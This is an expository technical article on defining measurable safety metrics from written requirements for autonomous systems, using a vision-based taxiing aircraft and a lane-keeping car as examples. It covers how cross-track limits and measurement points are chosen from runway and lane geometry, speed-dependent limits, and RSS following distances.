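# Turning written safety requirements into measurable functions for autonomous systems with learned components

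## The task, and the taxiing aircraft used as the example

A safety requirement for an autonomous system is a statement of what the system must or must not do if it is to count as safe, and it usually starts out as a sentence. Sharifi, Stocco and Briand (2024), in *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting*, use this one, for an aircraft that steers itself along a runway: "the system shall not deviate from the centerline more than 5 m". People can agree on that in a meeting. To test an aircraft against it, someone has to turn it into a function that takes the system state (the physical quantities that describe the aircraft and its surroundings at one moment) and returns a number. Their function is

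f(t) = |cte(t)| − 5

where cte, the cross-track error, is the sideways distance in metres between the aircraft and the centerline at time t. Sharifi and colleagues call such a function a safety metric. When f is zero or positive, the aircraft has broken the requirement. When f is negative, the aircraft meets it, and the size of the number is the distance to the limit.

Suppose the aircraft is 3.2 m to the right of the centerline. Then f = 3.2 − 5 = −1.8, so the requirement holds with 1.8 m to spare. Now put the aircraft 5.4 m to the left. Distances to the left count as negative, so cte is −5.4, the absolute value drops the sign, and f = 5.4 − 5 = +0.4. The aircraft is 40 cm over. (At exactly 5 m the function returns zero, which counts as a violation, although the English sentence, read strictly, allows 5 m. For a measured distance this hardly matters, but it is a first small case of the translation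 settling something that the sentence left alone.)

A verdict of pass or fail would throw most of this away. Take two simulated runs, one in which the aircraft never strays past 1 m and one in which it gets to 4.9 m. Both pass. The highest values of f over the two runs are −4.0 and −0.1, and a tester who has those numbers knows which run to look at. This matters most when failures are rare, because a search program that gets nothing but passes has no way to tell whether its test conditions are getting closer to a failure. VerifAI, the testing toolkit that Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, applied to a taxiing aircraft, works with a number of this kind and can use the result of each run to choose the next one. (Their number has the opposite sign: it is positive when the aircraft meets the requirement.)

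The value of f has the same units as the quantity it is computed from, which limits comparisons between requirements. Sharifi and colleagues have a second requirement, that the aircraft should point no more than 5° away from the direction of the centerline, and a margin of 1.8 m can't be compared with a margin of 1.8°. f also doesn't measure harm. The runway described in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) has edges 10 m from the centerline, so an aircraft 5.4 m from the centerline would violate the distance requirement but still be on the runway.

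Sharifi and colleagues remark in passing that the exact definition of f depends on the context and varies with the system and the requirement, but settling that definition is most of the work. "The system" is a whole aircraft, so somebody must choose which point on it to measure from. Sharifi and colleagues use the centre of the aircraft, while Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2020), in *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems*, use the nose wheel, and the two points give different values whenever the aircraft sits at an angle to the line. The 5 m limit needs a reason, since other teams have set 1.5 m, 2 m or the runway edge for much the same task. Perhaps the limit should be smaller at high speed or on narrow pavement. "Shall not" could mean never, not for longer than a second or two, or no more than some very small number of violations per million taxi runs, since no engineer can promise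 none. Somebody must also decide whether the cte comes from the aircraft's true position or from the position its own software estimates, which may be wrong at exactly the moment when f is close to zero.

### The taxiing system

TaxiNet is an experimental system that Boeing developed for Assured Autonomy, a project of the US defense research agency DARPA. As Fremont and colleagues describe it, a neural network takes each image from a forward-facing camera on the right wing and estimates cte and the heading error, he, which is the angle between the direction the aircraft points and the centerline. A conventional handwritten controller turns the two estimates into a steering angle. The network is the learned component, because its behavior comes from training data and not from rules that a programmer wrote. The version that an industrial partner supplied to Asaadi and colleagues has on the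 order of 100 layers and more than two million adjustable parameters, so engineers cannot review it line by line as they would ordinary flight software.

Several groups use much smaller networks of this kind. *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (2020) describes one with only 32 units across its three hidden layers. It receives one image per second, shrunk to 8 by 16 pixels, from a camera on the wing of a simulated Cessna 208B Grand Caravan taxiing at 5 m/s. Programs that try to prove properties of neural networks can handle one this small. Sharifi and colleagues used the small open-source network TinyTaxiNet because they could not get access to Boeing's network. The task is still in use as a test problem. Akinwande and colleagues work on it in 2026, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026)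 lists an image-based taxiing controller among its benchmarks.

The images come from X-Plane, a commercial flight simulator. *Input Prioritization for Testing Neural Networks* (2019) cites the high cost of operating a real aircraft as the reason. The simulator also helps with the safety metric because it holds the exact position of the aircraft, so a tester can read out the actual cte and he at every moment and compare them with the estimates. Engineers call such actual values ground truth, and f, as defined above, takes them as input. He and Schumann (2024), in *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, point out that the signals available on board an aircraft in service cannot contain ground truth, and they treat even the satellite position as unverified. Simulation also has a drawback. Akinwande and colleagues, who replace the camera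 with a learned image generator, trained and tested it on simulated frames only, and they state that no formal guarantee connects the generator to the real camera.

### The closed loop

The controller steers the aircraft, the aircraft moves, the camera takes a picture from the new position, and the network's next estimate comes from that picture. In this arrangement, a closed loop, the output of a component changes its own next input. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, give what is probably the smallest complete version of it, in three lines:

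p ← p + v · Δt · sin θ

θ ← θ + (v / L) · Δt · tan φ

φ = −0.74 p̂ − 0.44 θ̂

Here p is the actual cte, θ the actual heading error, φ the steering angle, v the speed (5 m/s), L the distance between the front and back wheels (5 m) and Δt a short time step. Hats mark the network's estimates. The first two lines describe how the aircraft moves, using only true quantities, but the third sets the steering angle from the estimates alone.

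In this example, the angles in the third line are in degrees, since radians would give absurd steering angles with these coefficients. The controller holds each steering angle for one second, as it does in the version that Akinwande and colleagues describe. The aircraft starts 3.2 m to the right of the centerline and parallel to it, so f = −1.8. If the network estimates both quantities correctly, the controller sets φ = −0.74 × 3.2 ≈ −2.4°, a slight left turn. One second later the aircraft is about 3.1 m out, pointing 2.4° toward the line, and f has fallen to −1.9. If the network instead puts the aircraft 1 m to the left of the line, the controller sets φ = +0.74° and steers right. After one second the aircraft is 3.23 m out and pointing away from the line. The extra 3 cm is negligible by itself, and the controller will undo it if the next estimate is correct. But the next image comes from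 a slightly worse position, and if the network is wrong about that one too, the error grows.

Suppose instead that the network makes a constant error, estimating cte 5.4 m too high wherever the aircraft is. The controller, working as designed, steers the aircraft to the line where the estimate is zero, 5.4 m to the left of the real centerline, and keeps it there. On that line, f = +0.4 for the rest of the run. Computing the metric from the network's estimate instead of the ground truth would give |0| − 5 = −5, the best possible value. In many of Sharifi and colleagues' simulations, the aircraft did settle on a line parallel to the centerline and more than 5 m away from it, and continued taxiing along that line.

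The network's errors also depend on the aircraft's position and heading. *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022) traces some failures of a taxiing system to the position of the camera. Because the camera is on the right wing, its view differs between the two sides of the centerline, and the network makes unusually large position errors at certain combinations of offset and heading. The aircraft's earlier steering therefore affects which errors it encounters later, and an average error over a fixed set of test images will not reveal this effect.

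### Requirements on the aircraft and requirements on the network

The 5 m sentence is a requirement on the whole system, since it concerns the aircraft's actual position and does not mention the network. A requirement on the learned component would concern the network's output, for example that its estimate of cte should lie within half a metre of the true value. Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2019), in *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components*, treat the network as a kind of sensor and call the difference between its estimate and the true value the sensor error. In their view, safety is largely meaningful only for a system in its context, although component properties such as accuracy affect it.

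The accuracy of the network and the safety of the aircraft are separate requirements, because an inaccurate network does not necessarily make the aircraft unsafe. He and Schumann compared two networks for the taxiing task. One had a small bias when the aircraft was to the left of the line, and the other was substantially off at larger distances to the right. Both performed satisfactorily in the complete system, which He and Schumann attributed to the robustness of the controller. In a road example from Sharifi and colleagues, a car's network mistakes a horse-drawn carriage for a truck, but the car still keeps a safe distance, so the error creates no hazard.

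Network errors can still be the sole cause of a failure. Fremont and colleagues reran conditions in which the aircraft had failed to reach the centerline and stay near it, changing only the controller's inputs from the network's estimates of cte and he to the ground truth values. The aircraft then met the requirement every time, so the controller could do the task and the network's mispredictions caused the failures. Neither the written 5 m requirement nor a test of the network alone can determine how large an error the loop can tolerate, or for how long.

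Writing the safety requirement about the aircraft is also more practical. Katz and colleagues observe that it is easy to give a range of values for cte and he, while describing the same region in terms of the network's input would require defining every arrangement of pixels that looks like a runway. The component has requirements too, and He and Schumann put both kinds in one list. For example, an aircraft near the right border of the runway must not keep pointing to the right for an extended time (they mention 10 seconds), which is a safety requirement on the system. The network's estimates must not "jump around" from one moment to the next, which is a performance requirement on the component.

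### Who needs the function

Testers need f both to find failures and to understand them. Fremont and colleagues simulated over 4,000 runs and plotted their version of f against the time of day, the clouds and the starting point on the runway. Results were similar along most of the runway. Between about 1,350 and 1,500 m from its start, however, the values fell to around −30, which in their sign convention means a miss of about 30 m. The airport map showed another runway crossing there. Pass/fail results alone would have shown a problem at that spot, but not that the aircraft was leaving the runway altogether.

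Proving safety requires less of the function f than testing a sample of runs does. The proof software computes which states the closed loop can reach and checks that none of them is unsafe, so it needs only the boundary where f reaches zero. Akinwande and colleagues define the unsafe states as those with |p| > 10.

A run-time monitor checks the system during operation and can switch control to a simpler, trusted fallback when something is going wrong. It needs the distance to the limit, and preferably a forecast of that distance, because a warning issued when f reaches zero is too late. Sharifi and colleagues defined their metric so that its next few values could be forecast for this purpose. Run-time monitoring is also the hardest use of f, because the monitor has to work without ground truth.

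Certification authorities need the function as evidence. He and Schumann note that DO-178C, the established standard for flight software, applies to traditional software and does not cover machine learning. They work instead from guidance that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency published in 2021. Its objectives include defining metrics for the performance and reliability of the learned component and carrying out a safety assessment of the system. Asaadi and colleagues expect regulators to ask for assurance of both the component and the system. This is already normal practice for civil aircraft, where individual components have to meet their own minimum performance standards. An applicant who submits f would also have to defend the choices made in defining it, starting with the point on the aircraft and the 5 m.

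## Choosing what to measure and where to set the limit

Published work on the taxiing task measures cross-track error from the centerline to three different references on the aircraft. Asaadi and colleagues (2020) chose the nose wheel, and Sharifi and colleagues chose the center of the aircraft. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024), by Denney and Pai, who had both worked on the nose-wheel version, uses the body axis, the line from nose to tail. All three give the same number when the aircraft is parallel to the centerline.

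At an angle they come apart. Take an aircraft whose nose wheel is 5 m ahead of its main wheels, and put the midpoint between the main wheels exactly on the centerline. With a heading error of 5°, the nose wheel is 5 × sin 5° ≈ 0.44 m off the line. With 30°, the largest angle at which Fremont and colleagues started their runs, it is 2.5 m off. Under a limit of 1.5 m, the aircraft is perfectly placed if the tester measures at the main wheels and a full metre over if the tester measures at the nose. The body axis doesn't settle the matter, because an axis at an angle to the centerline is a different distance from it at every point along its length. (Denney and Pai give their definition in one sentence of an example, and probably had an aircraft pointing more or less straight ahead in mind.)

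In a turn, the main wheels also follow a different path from the nose wheel. When the nose wheel follows a curved line of radius R, main wheels a distance L behind it settle onto a tighter curve, of radius √(R² − L²). With R = 50 m and L = 5 m, the difference is 25 cm. With L = 25 m, which is roughly right for a large airliner, the difference is 6.7 m. In both cases, cte measured at the nose wheel stays zero. The nose wheel therefore suits a requirement about steering accuracy, because that wheel is supposed to follow the line, but a requirement about staying on the pavement needs to be measured at the wheel nearest the edge.

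### The reference line

The centerline in f also needs a definition, because it is a line of coordinates rather than the painted marking. Fremont and colleagues aligned their coordinate system with the runway, and Sharifi and colleagues take the difference between the satellite-based positions of the aircraft and the centerline. The network, however, receives only the camera image. The markings disappear from the images where another runway crosses the test runway, which is also where the aircraft strayed furthest. A metric based on visible paint would have been undefined there. A line of coordinates has no such gaps, but it requires an accurate map.

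A taxi route from a gate to a runway has bends and junctions, so the reference is a path, not a straight line. Pinto, Corso and Schmerling (2023), in *Leveraging Compositional Methods for Modeling and Verification of an Autonomous Taxi System*, formalize "shall follow the centerline" for such a route. They join the centerlines of successive taxiways into one path and require that, for every distance p, an aircraft that has travelled p metres is within a distance δ of the point p metres along the path. They do not specify a value for δ.

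This is stricter than a limit on cte, because the aircraft has to keep up with a particular point as well as stay near the line. An aircraft that zigzags at 5° for a kilometre advances only about 996.2 m along the path, so it ends up 3.8 m behind its point, however narrow the zigzags are. With δ = 2 m, it has broken the requirement even if it was never more than a few centimetres from the line. Someone who asks an aircraft to follow a line probably doesn't intend that. Each point on the path also has a heading, so whoever sets δ has to decide how many degrees of heading error count as much as a metre of distance.

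A quantity's name is not much help in working out what it measures. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026) deals with a software replica of UK airspace and uses "cross-track error" for the distance between an aircraft's predicted and recorded positions, measured at right angles to its recorded heading. The error is not measured from a painted line or from the aircraft's route, so an aircraft far off its route scores zero if the replica predicted the same deviation.

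### Sign and unit

Asaadi and colleagues treat cte as a signed number, negative to the left of the centerline, and apply their 2 m limit to its absolute value. Fremont and colleagues translate Boeing's requirement, that the aircraft stay within 1.5 m of the centerline, into the condition

CTE ≤ 1.5

at every moment of the run. This formula lacks the absolute-value bars. If CTE is signed, an aircraft 8 m off on the negative side passes, since −8 is less than 1.5. It even passes with distinction. Its margin is 1.5 − (−8) = 9.5 m, against 1.5 m for an aircraft exactly on the line, and a search program looking for low margins would stay away from that side of the runway altogether.

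The mistake is most likely only in the printed formula. Fremont and colleagues explain their score as "the greatest deviation" beyond 1.5 m, which makes sense only for a magnitude. (Their explanation also has a small sign problem, because a deviation beyond the limit is positive and their score is negative for a failing run.) But they describe CTE as a left-right offset, and their runs start up to 8 m to either side, so a checker that uses the formula as printed would miss failures on one side.

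Taking the absolute value is itself a choice, since it assumes that both sides are equally dangerous. If building work closes part of the pavement on the left, the metric needs two limits:

f = max(cte − r, −cte − l)

with r the limit on the right and l the limit on the left. When both are 5 m this reduces to |cte| − 5.

Some analyses replace exact measurements with coarse steps, because the software that computes the probability of reaching a state can handle only a limited number of states. The limit has to be chosen before the steps, so that a boundary between steps can be placed at the limit. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) divides the range from −8 m to 8 m into five steps of 3.2 m each, and headings from −35° to 35° into three steps of about 23°. Everything beyond 8 m or 35° is a single error state. An aircraft 4.9 m to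 the right of the line and one 7.9 m to the right fall into the same step, so the model can be used to check whether the aircraft passes 8 m but not whether it passes 5 m. It can't be used to check a heading limit of 5° either, because 5° lies inside the middle step. Asaadi and colleagues use nine steps, with boundaries at −2 m and 2 m, where their limit is.

Rescaling can also move the zero. Before training their forecasting models, Sharifi and colleagues normalize the values of f by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation. Zero then marks the average value instead of the limit, so one has to convert a forecast back to the original units before using its sign to predict a violation.

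### Four published limits

In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) analysed Boeing's system on taxiways and used the widest limits of the four teams in the table.

| Limit on cte | Limit on heading error | Measured from | Source of the number | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m | none | "the plane" | Boeing's main requirement for TaxiNet | Fremont and colleagues |
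| 2 m | none | nose wheel | professional pilots, consulted by the industrial partner | Asaadi and colleagues |
| 5 m | 5° | centre of the aircraft | size of the aircraft and its taxiing speed | Sharifi and colleagues |
| 8 m | 35° | "the airplane" | taxiway dimensions, indicated by the industrial partner | Păsăreanu and colleagues |

An aircraft 3 m from the line breaks the first two limits and meets the other two. These limits don't contradict one another, because the teams were asking different questions, on different surfaces and in some cases with different aircraft.

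The 1.5 m and 2 m limits concern performance, meaning how closely a working system should track the line. Asaadi and colleagues count an offset beyond 2 m as a reliability failure and attach a probability to it. Their corresponding safety property is that the aircraft does not veer off the side of the runway, and its limit is half the width of the pavement. Denney and Pai also separate a functional objective, keeping cte and heading error within set bounds, from a safety objective, not departing from the side of the runway. In their diagram of how an accident develops, exceeding the allowed offset is the hazard and leaving the runway is its possible consequence. Emergency braking comes between the two, as the last chance to prevent the consequence.

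The 8 m limit marks the point where harm begins. Păsăreanu and colleagues paraphrase it as "the airplane shall never leave the taxiway". Their 35° limit addresses a different harm: an aircraft at a larger angle would be difficult to manoeuvre back. A companion paper, *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023), defines the same kind of property on the aircraft's actual states. A harm limit requires this because whether a wheel goes into the grass depends on where the aircraft is, not on what the network estimated.

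The 5 m limit is harder to interpret. Sharifi and colleagues call it a safety requirement, yet an aircraft that breaks it can still be on the runway. They reasonably cite the aircraft's size and taxiing speed as its basis, but the passage that sets the limit includes no calculation of 5 m from them. They also say the value is in line with other studies of the task, although none of the other three teams in the table uses it. The limit is probably best read as a warning line between poor tracking and an accident.

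Results for one kind of limit are a surprisingly poor guide to results for the other. Fremont and colleagues recorded both performance and runway excursions in their simulations, using a version of the 1.5 m requirement that gives the aircraft 10 seconds to reach the line. With the original network, 55.2% of runs met the requirement and 9.1% left the runway, so only around one failure in five ended off the runway. They then retrained the network on new images. One retrained version met the requirement in 82% of runs and left the runway in 3.9%. Another, whose training conditions they had spread more evenly, met the requirement in 83% of runs and left the runway in 0.6%, less than a sixth as often.

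Denney and Pai give a reason for a safety case to keep the performance limit as well as the limit at the edge of the pavement. Suppose an operator wants aircraft to spend less time on the runway and, in clear weather on a wide runway, allows larger values of cte than before. If nothing bad happens, the looser bound starts to look safe, and the operator may loosen some other protection too. Denney and Pai call this rise in risk without any recorded incident practical drift. A fallback needs the margin between the performance limit and the harm limit to act, and an operator who watches only for excursions will not notice that margin shrinking.

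### From the pavement to the limit

A harm limit can be worked out from dimensions. In this constructed example, the edge of the pavement is 8 m from the centerline and the main wheels are 3 m apart, so each is 1.5 m from the body axis. While the aircraft is parallel to the line, the outer wheel is at |cte| + 1.5, and it reaches the edge when cte is 6.5 m. The metric is

f = |cte| + 1.5 − 8 = |cte| − 6.5

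An aircraft with a cte of 6.8 m has a wheel 30 cm off the pavement, and this function returns +0.3. The function |cte| − 8 returns −1.2 for the same aircraft because it treats the aircraft as a single point. The 8 m limit used by Păsăreanu and colleagues has this defect if it is the half-width of the taxiway, but not if someone already subtracted the distance from the aircraft's centerline to its outer wheels.

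Heading complicates the calculation. If the nose wheel is again 5 m ahead of the main wheels and the aircraft is turned 35° toward the edge, the nose wheel is 2.9 m further out than the midpoint between the main wheels. It leaves the pavement when that midpoint is only 5.1 m from the centerline. A state can therefore satisfy both |cte| ≤ 8 and |he| ≤ 35° with a wheel well into the grass.

Airport designers solve the same problem in the other direction, starting from the aircraft and working out how wide the surface must be. ICAO, the International Civil Aviation Organization, has used a formula of this kind in a proposal about the graded strip beside a taxiway, the ground prepared for an aircraft that accidentally runs off the pavement:

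½ × wheel span + deviation + increment

where the wheel span is measured across the outer main wheels. The deviation is an allowance for wandering off the line and the increment is a further buffer. Applied to the pavement of the example, the formula gives 8 = 1.5 + deviation + increment, so 6.5 m is available for the two together. With the pilots' 2 m as the deviation, 4.5 m of buffer remains. With the 5 m of Sharifi and colleagues, 1.5 m remains. A performance limit and a harm limit can thus come out of one calculation, the harm limit being the performance limit plus the buffer.

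The US Federal Aviation Administration sorts aircraft into design groups and sets different taxiway dimensions for each. An early version of these standards, FAA (1973), set the width of straight taxiways at 50, 75, 100 or 125 feet, which puts the edge between 7.6 and 19 m from the centerline. A limit of 8 m from the centerline would be off the pavement on the narrowest of these taxiways and needlessly strict on the widest.

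The agency also specifies a taxiway edge safety margin, the clearance between the wheels and the edge of the pavement. For the largest aircraft, FAA (2011) cut this margin from 20 feet to 15 (6.1 m to 4.6 m) and narrowed the taxiway from 100 feet to 82, based on studies of how far Boeing 747s wander from the line at three airports. A draft revision, FAA (2020), gives a margin of 14 feet (4.25 m) for taxiway design groups 5 and 6. The FAA has revised the circular since, most recently in *Airport Design* (2024), so an engineer would need to take the current value for the particular aircraft from that version.

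On a straight taxiway that leaves exactly 4.25 m between the wheels and the edge when the aircraft is on the line, a wheel reaches the edge at a cte of 4.25 m. The aircraft could therefore meet the 5 m requirement with a wheel off the pavement. The 747 studies observed piloted aircraft, so a margin based on them applies to an autonomous system only if that system wanders no further than the pilots did.

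Near buildings or parked aircraft, a wingtip may hit something before a wheel leaves the pavement, because the wing extends well beyond the wheels. A report from the US National Academies attributes the need for wingtip clearance to the fact that pilots of most modern jets can't see their wingtips. For taxilanes, where aircraft move slowly near their stands, the report gives the distance from the centerline to the nearest object as 0.6 times the wingspan plus 10 feet, or 12.65 m for an aircraft with a 16 m wingspan. That aircraft's wingtip is 8 m from the body axis, so it touches an object at that distance when cte reaches 4.65 m. With the dimensions of the example above, this is almost 2 m less than the cte at which a wheel would leave the pavement.

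ICAO's proposal deals with the same mismatch. The existing rules base the distance to objects on wingspan, and the proposal would base the size of the graded strip on wheel span, because under the current values an aircraft could strike an object long before it left the strip. The point to measure on the aircraft therefore depends on the harm. It is a main wheel or the nose wheel for the edge of the pavement and a wingtip for a building. If both harms are possible, the metric can be the larger of the two values of f, which becomes zero at whichever limit the aircraft reaches first.

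### The same 5 m for a car

In section 6.1 of their paper, Sharifi and colleagues apply the same method to a car that keeps to the middle of a simulated track. Unlike the aircraft's network, the car's network turns a camera image directly into a steering angle without estimating cte. This difference doesn't affect the metric, which depends only on the car's actual position. The formula is again |cte| − 5.

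But the car's limit comes from the width of the track and the size and speed of the car. At 5 m the car has less than half a metre of clearance from the edge, so this is very nearly a harm limit. A car one metre wider would already be over the edge when f reached zero. The aircraft's 5 m limit is not tied to the edge of the surface. On the runway with edges at 10 m, an aircraft with wheels 3 m apart would still have 3.5 m to spare at that limit. On an ordinary road, a car 1.8 m wide in the middle of a 3.5 m lane crosses the lane marking after drifting 85 cm, so a 5 m limit would accept a car driving in the next lane.

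The shared 5 m limit also makes the results look more comparable than they are. In Sharifi and colleagues' test data, 52% of the aircraft scenarios and 33.7% of the car episodes contain violations of the limit. The lower rate doesn't mean that the car does better, because in every one of those car episodes it came within half a metre of leaving the track, or left it. The car's recordings also end at the worst moments, because Sharifi and colleagues cut them when the car leaves the track completely and the simulator puts it back at the next waypoint.

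## Limits that change with speed, geometry and situation

A constant limit on cte does not depend on the aircraft's heading or speed. For an aircraft 6.5 m to the right of the centerline and pointing 5° further right, the 8 m taxiway limit that Păsăreanu and colleagues used gives |cte| − 8 = −1.5 at any speed. At 5 m/s the aircraft moves outward by 44 cm each second and reaches the limit in 3.4 seconds. At 25 knots (12.9 m/s) it reaches the limit in 1.3 seconds, which may be less time than a fallback needs to react.

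One repair is to apply the limit to the position the aircraft will reach shortly if nobody corrects its course:

f = |cte + v·sin(he)·τ| − 8

Here v is the speed, he is positive when the aircraft points to the right, and τ is the time to look ahead. The product v·sin(he) is the sideways speed. With τ = 2 s and a cte of 6.5 m, the results are:

| Speed | Heading | Projected cte | f with projection | f with constant limit |
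|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 5° outward | 7.4 m | −0.6 | −1.5 |
| 25 knots | 5° outward | 8.7 m | +0.7 | −1.5 |
| 25 knots | 5° inward | 4.3 m | −3.7 | −1.5 |

All three aircraft pass under the constant limit. Under the projection, the fast aircraft heading for the grass fails, and the one returning to the line passes with a comfortable margin. The projection is equivalent to a limit on the current cross-track error that changes with speed and heading. An aircraft heading 5° outward may be up to 7.1 m from the line at 5 m/s, but only 5.8 m at 25 knots.

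The formula has a hole, however. An aircraft 8.5 m from the line, already past the limit, gets −1.7 if it is returning at 25 knots and 5°, because its projected position is 6.3 m. To close the hole, the metric can take the larger of the two distances:

f = max(|cte|, |cte + v·sin(he)·τ|) − 8

Two points are enough because the projection is a straight line and the aircraft is furthest from the centerline at one end of the projection.

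The look-ahead time needs a justification, just as the 8 m limit does. It should cover the time a fallback takes to detect the problem and turn the aircraft (the 2 seconds here are only for illustration). A longer time isn't necessarily safer. With τ = 10 s, an aircraft exactly on the centerline at 25 knots fails as soon as its heading is 4° off, although any working controller would correct the heading long before the aircraft reached the edge.

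### Lane width and curves

For a car in a lane, the limit depends on the sizes of both. Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2024), in *LSM*, use the formula

tolerable sideways error = (w_l − w_v) / 2

where w_l is the width of the lane and w_v the width of the vehicle. This gives the 85 cm of the earlier example, a 1.8 m car in a 3.5 m lane. Chou, Sahin and colleagues (2018), in *Using control synthesis to generate corner cases*, arrive at a lane-keeping limit of 0.9 m in the same way, from a US lane of about 3.8 m and a car of about 2 m.

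German road planners allow for 0.70 m of sideways movement in urban lanes, 0.95 m on rural roads and 1.20 m on motorways, for the widest permitted vehicle (2.55 m). Gamerdinger and colleagues describe these figures as the whole range from the left boundary to the right, so a truck of that width in the middle of an urban lane has 0.35 m on each side. An engineer who set the limit on |cte| to 0.70 m would accept a truck up to 0.35 m over the line.

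The Lane Safety Metric (LSM) scores lane-marking detection systems from 0 to 1, based on the distance between the detected middle of the lane and the real one. The score falls only slightly until this error reaches 80% of the tolerable error. Beyond that, it depends on what a car following the wrong line would hit, and how fast. At 50 km/h, an error that would lead the car into another vehicle scores about 0.4, while one that would lead it onto a sidewalk scores 0, because the score for a collision with pedestrians is 0 above 40 km/h.

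Speed also determines how far ahead the system must detect the lane. Gamerdinger and colleagues require detection over the car's stopping distance plus 10%, which is about 16 m at 50 km/h. In one of their test cases, the car is travelling at 100 km/h and the system detects the left marking for only 30 m, which would be ample at 50 km/h. Braking at 7.5 m/s², the car would still be doing 65 km/h at the end of the detected stretch, and the score is zero.

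A curve leaves less room than a straight lane of the same width, because the car is a straight box in a bent corridor. Its front and rear corners come closest to the outer boundary, and the middle of its side comes closest to the inner one. Reid, Houts and colleagues (2019), in *Localization Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles*, calculate the largest box that fits. If r is the radius of the curve, w the lane width and y the length of the box, Pythagoras gives its width x:

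x = √((r + w/2)² − (y/2)²) + w/2 − r

The sideways limit is then (x − w_v)/2. Reid and colleagues apply it to the error in the car's estimated position, which must be small enough to establish with certainty that the car is inside its lane.

A passenger vehicle of the largest standard size measures 2.1 m by 5.8 m, and allowing 33 cm of position error at each end makes its box 6.46 m long. In a lane 3.0 m wide on a curve of 20 m radius, the widest box that fits is x = √(21.5² − 3.23²) + 1.5 − 20 ≈ 2.76 m. The sideways limit is therefore (2.76 − 2.1)/2 = 0.33 m, as Reid and colleagues also find. In a straight lane of the same width it would be 0.45 m. On a freeway with 3.6 m lanes and a curve radius of 150 m, the curve reduces the 75 cm limit by only about 3 cm. For local streets, Reid and colleagues set a final limit of 0.29 m, because errors in the car's estimated orientation take up the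 other 0.04 m.

The equal split between left and right assumes that the car follows the middle of the largest box, which lies about 12 cm to the inside of the lane's centerline. On that path, the car has 33 cm on each side. On the centerline, the same box leaves 45 cm on the inside and 21 cm on the outside. A metric based on |cte| would have to use the smaller limit, 21 cm, or the engineer could use the two-sided function from the previous section, with a different limit for each side.

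*Operational requirements for localization in autonomous vehicles* (2023) cites the US highway design formula, in which a curve's minimum radius grows with the square of the road's design speed. A tester who varies curvature and speed independently will therefore generate states that no road is designed for, such as 100 km/h on a 20 m curve. The limit also depends on its purpose. *Localization & Mapping Requirements for Level 2+ Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) keeps Reid's 0.33 m for staying in a lane on local roads, but allows 1.38 m where the car only needs to know which lane it is in.

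Where lane width varies, an engineer can account for it in the measured quantity and keep the limit fixed. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) divides a car's sideways position by the lane width, so the lane boundaries are always at ±½. A car that follows one boundary of a widening lane then counts as driving straight ahead. However, a limit on the position of the car's centre still depends on lane width, because the car's own width is fixed. A 1.8 m wide car reaches the marking when its centre is 0.24 lane widths from the middle of a 3.5 m lane, compared with 0.20 in a 3.0 m lane.

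### The distance to the car in front

"Do not crash" is easy to write as a function, since the gap to the car in front must stay above zero. As Chou and colleagues point out, it is also trivial to find a violation. If a slow car cuts in just ahead of a fast one, no controller can prevent the crash, and the tester has learned nothing about the controller. Cruise-control requirements therefore limit the time gap, which is the distance to the car in front divided by the following car's speed. Chou and colleagues formalize the requirement of the ISO standard for adaptive cruise control with a minimum time gap of 1.7 s and a minimum distance of 4 m. As a safety metric with the sign convention used here, that is

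f = max(1.7·v, 4) − h

where h is the distance to the car in front. The required distance is 24 m at 14 m/s (50 km/h) and 48 m at 28 m/s (100 km/h).

This formula omits the speed of the car in front. Suppose a car travelling at 28 m/s comes upon a stationary car 48 m ahead. The time gap is just sufficient, so the state passes. But a car braking at 8 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road, needs 49 m to stop from that speed, even if it reacts instantly.

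Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, who worked at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, include the front car's speed in their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). They start from a worst case. The front car suddenly brakes as hard as anyone may reasonably expect. The rear car takes some time to respond, may even be accelerating during that time, and then brakes at least at an agreed minimum rate. The safe distance is the gap at which the two cars just avoid touching:

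d_min = v_r·ρ + ½·a_accel·ρ² + (v_r + ρ·a_accel)² / (2·b_min) − v_f² / (2·b_max)

The first term is the distance the rear car covers at its current speed v_r during its response time ρ. The second is the extra distance it covers if it accelerates at a_accel during that time. The third is its braking distance from the resulting speed at its minimum braking rate b_min. The formula then subtracts the braking distance of the front car, which starts at speed v_f and brakes at the maximum rate b_max. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero.

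The formula compares only the places where the two cars stop, so we must also prove that they can't touch earlier. Because b_max is larger than b_min, once their speeds match, the front car is slower from then on, and the gap shrinks until both stop. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or once both have stopped.

The safety metric is f = d_min − d, where d is the actual gap. The table assumes both cars travel at the same speed and uses illustrative values of ρ = 1 s, a_accel = 2 m/s², b_min = 4 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s².

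| Part of the distance | 14 m/s | 28 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Response time at present speed | 14.0 m | 28.0 m |
| Acceleration during the response | 1.0 m | 1.0 m |
| Braking of the rear car | 32.0 m | 112.5 m |
| Braking of the front car | −12.3 m | −49.0 m |
| RSS safe distance | 34.8 m | 92.5 m |
| Time gap of 1.7 s | 23.8 m | 47.6 m |

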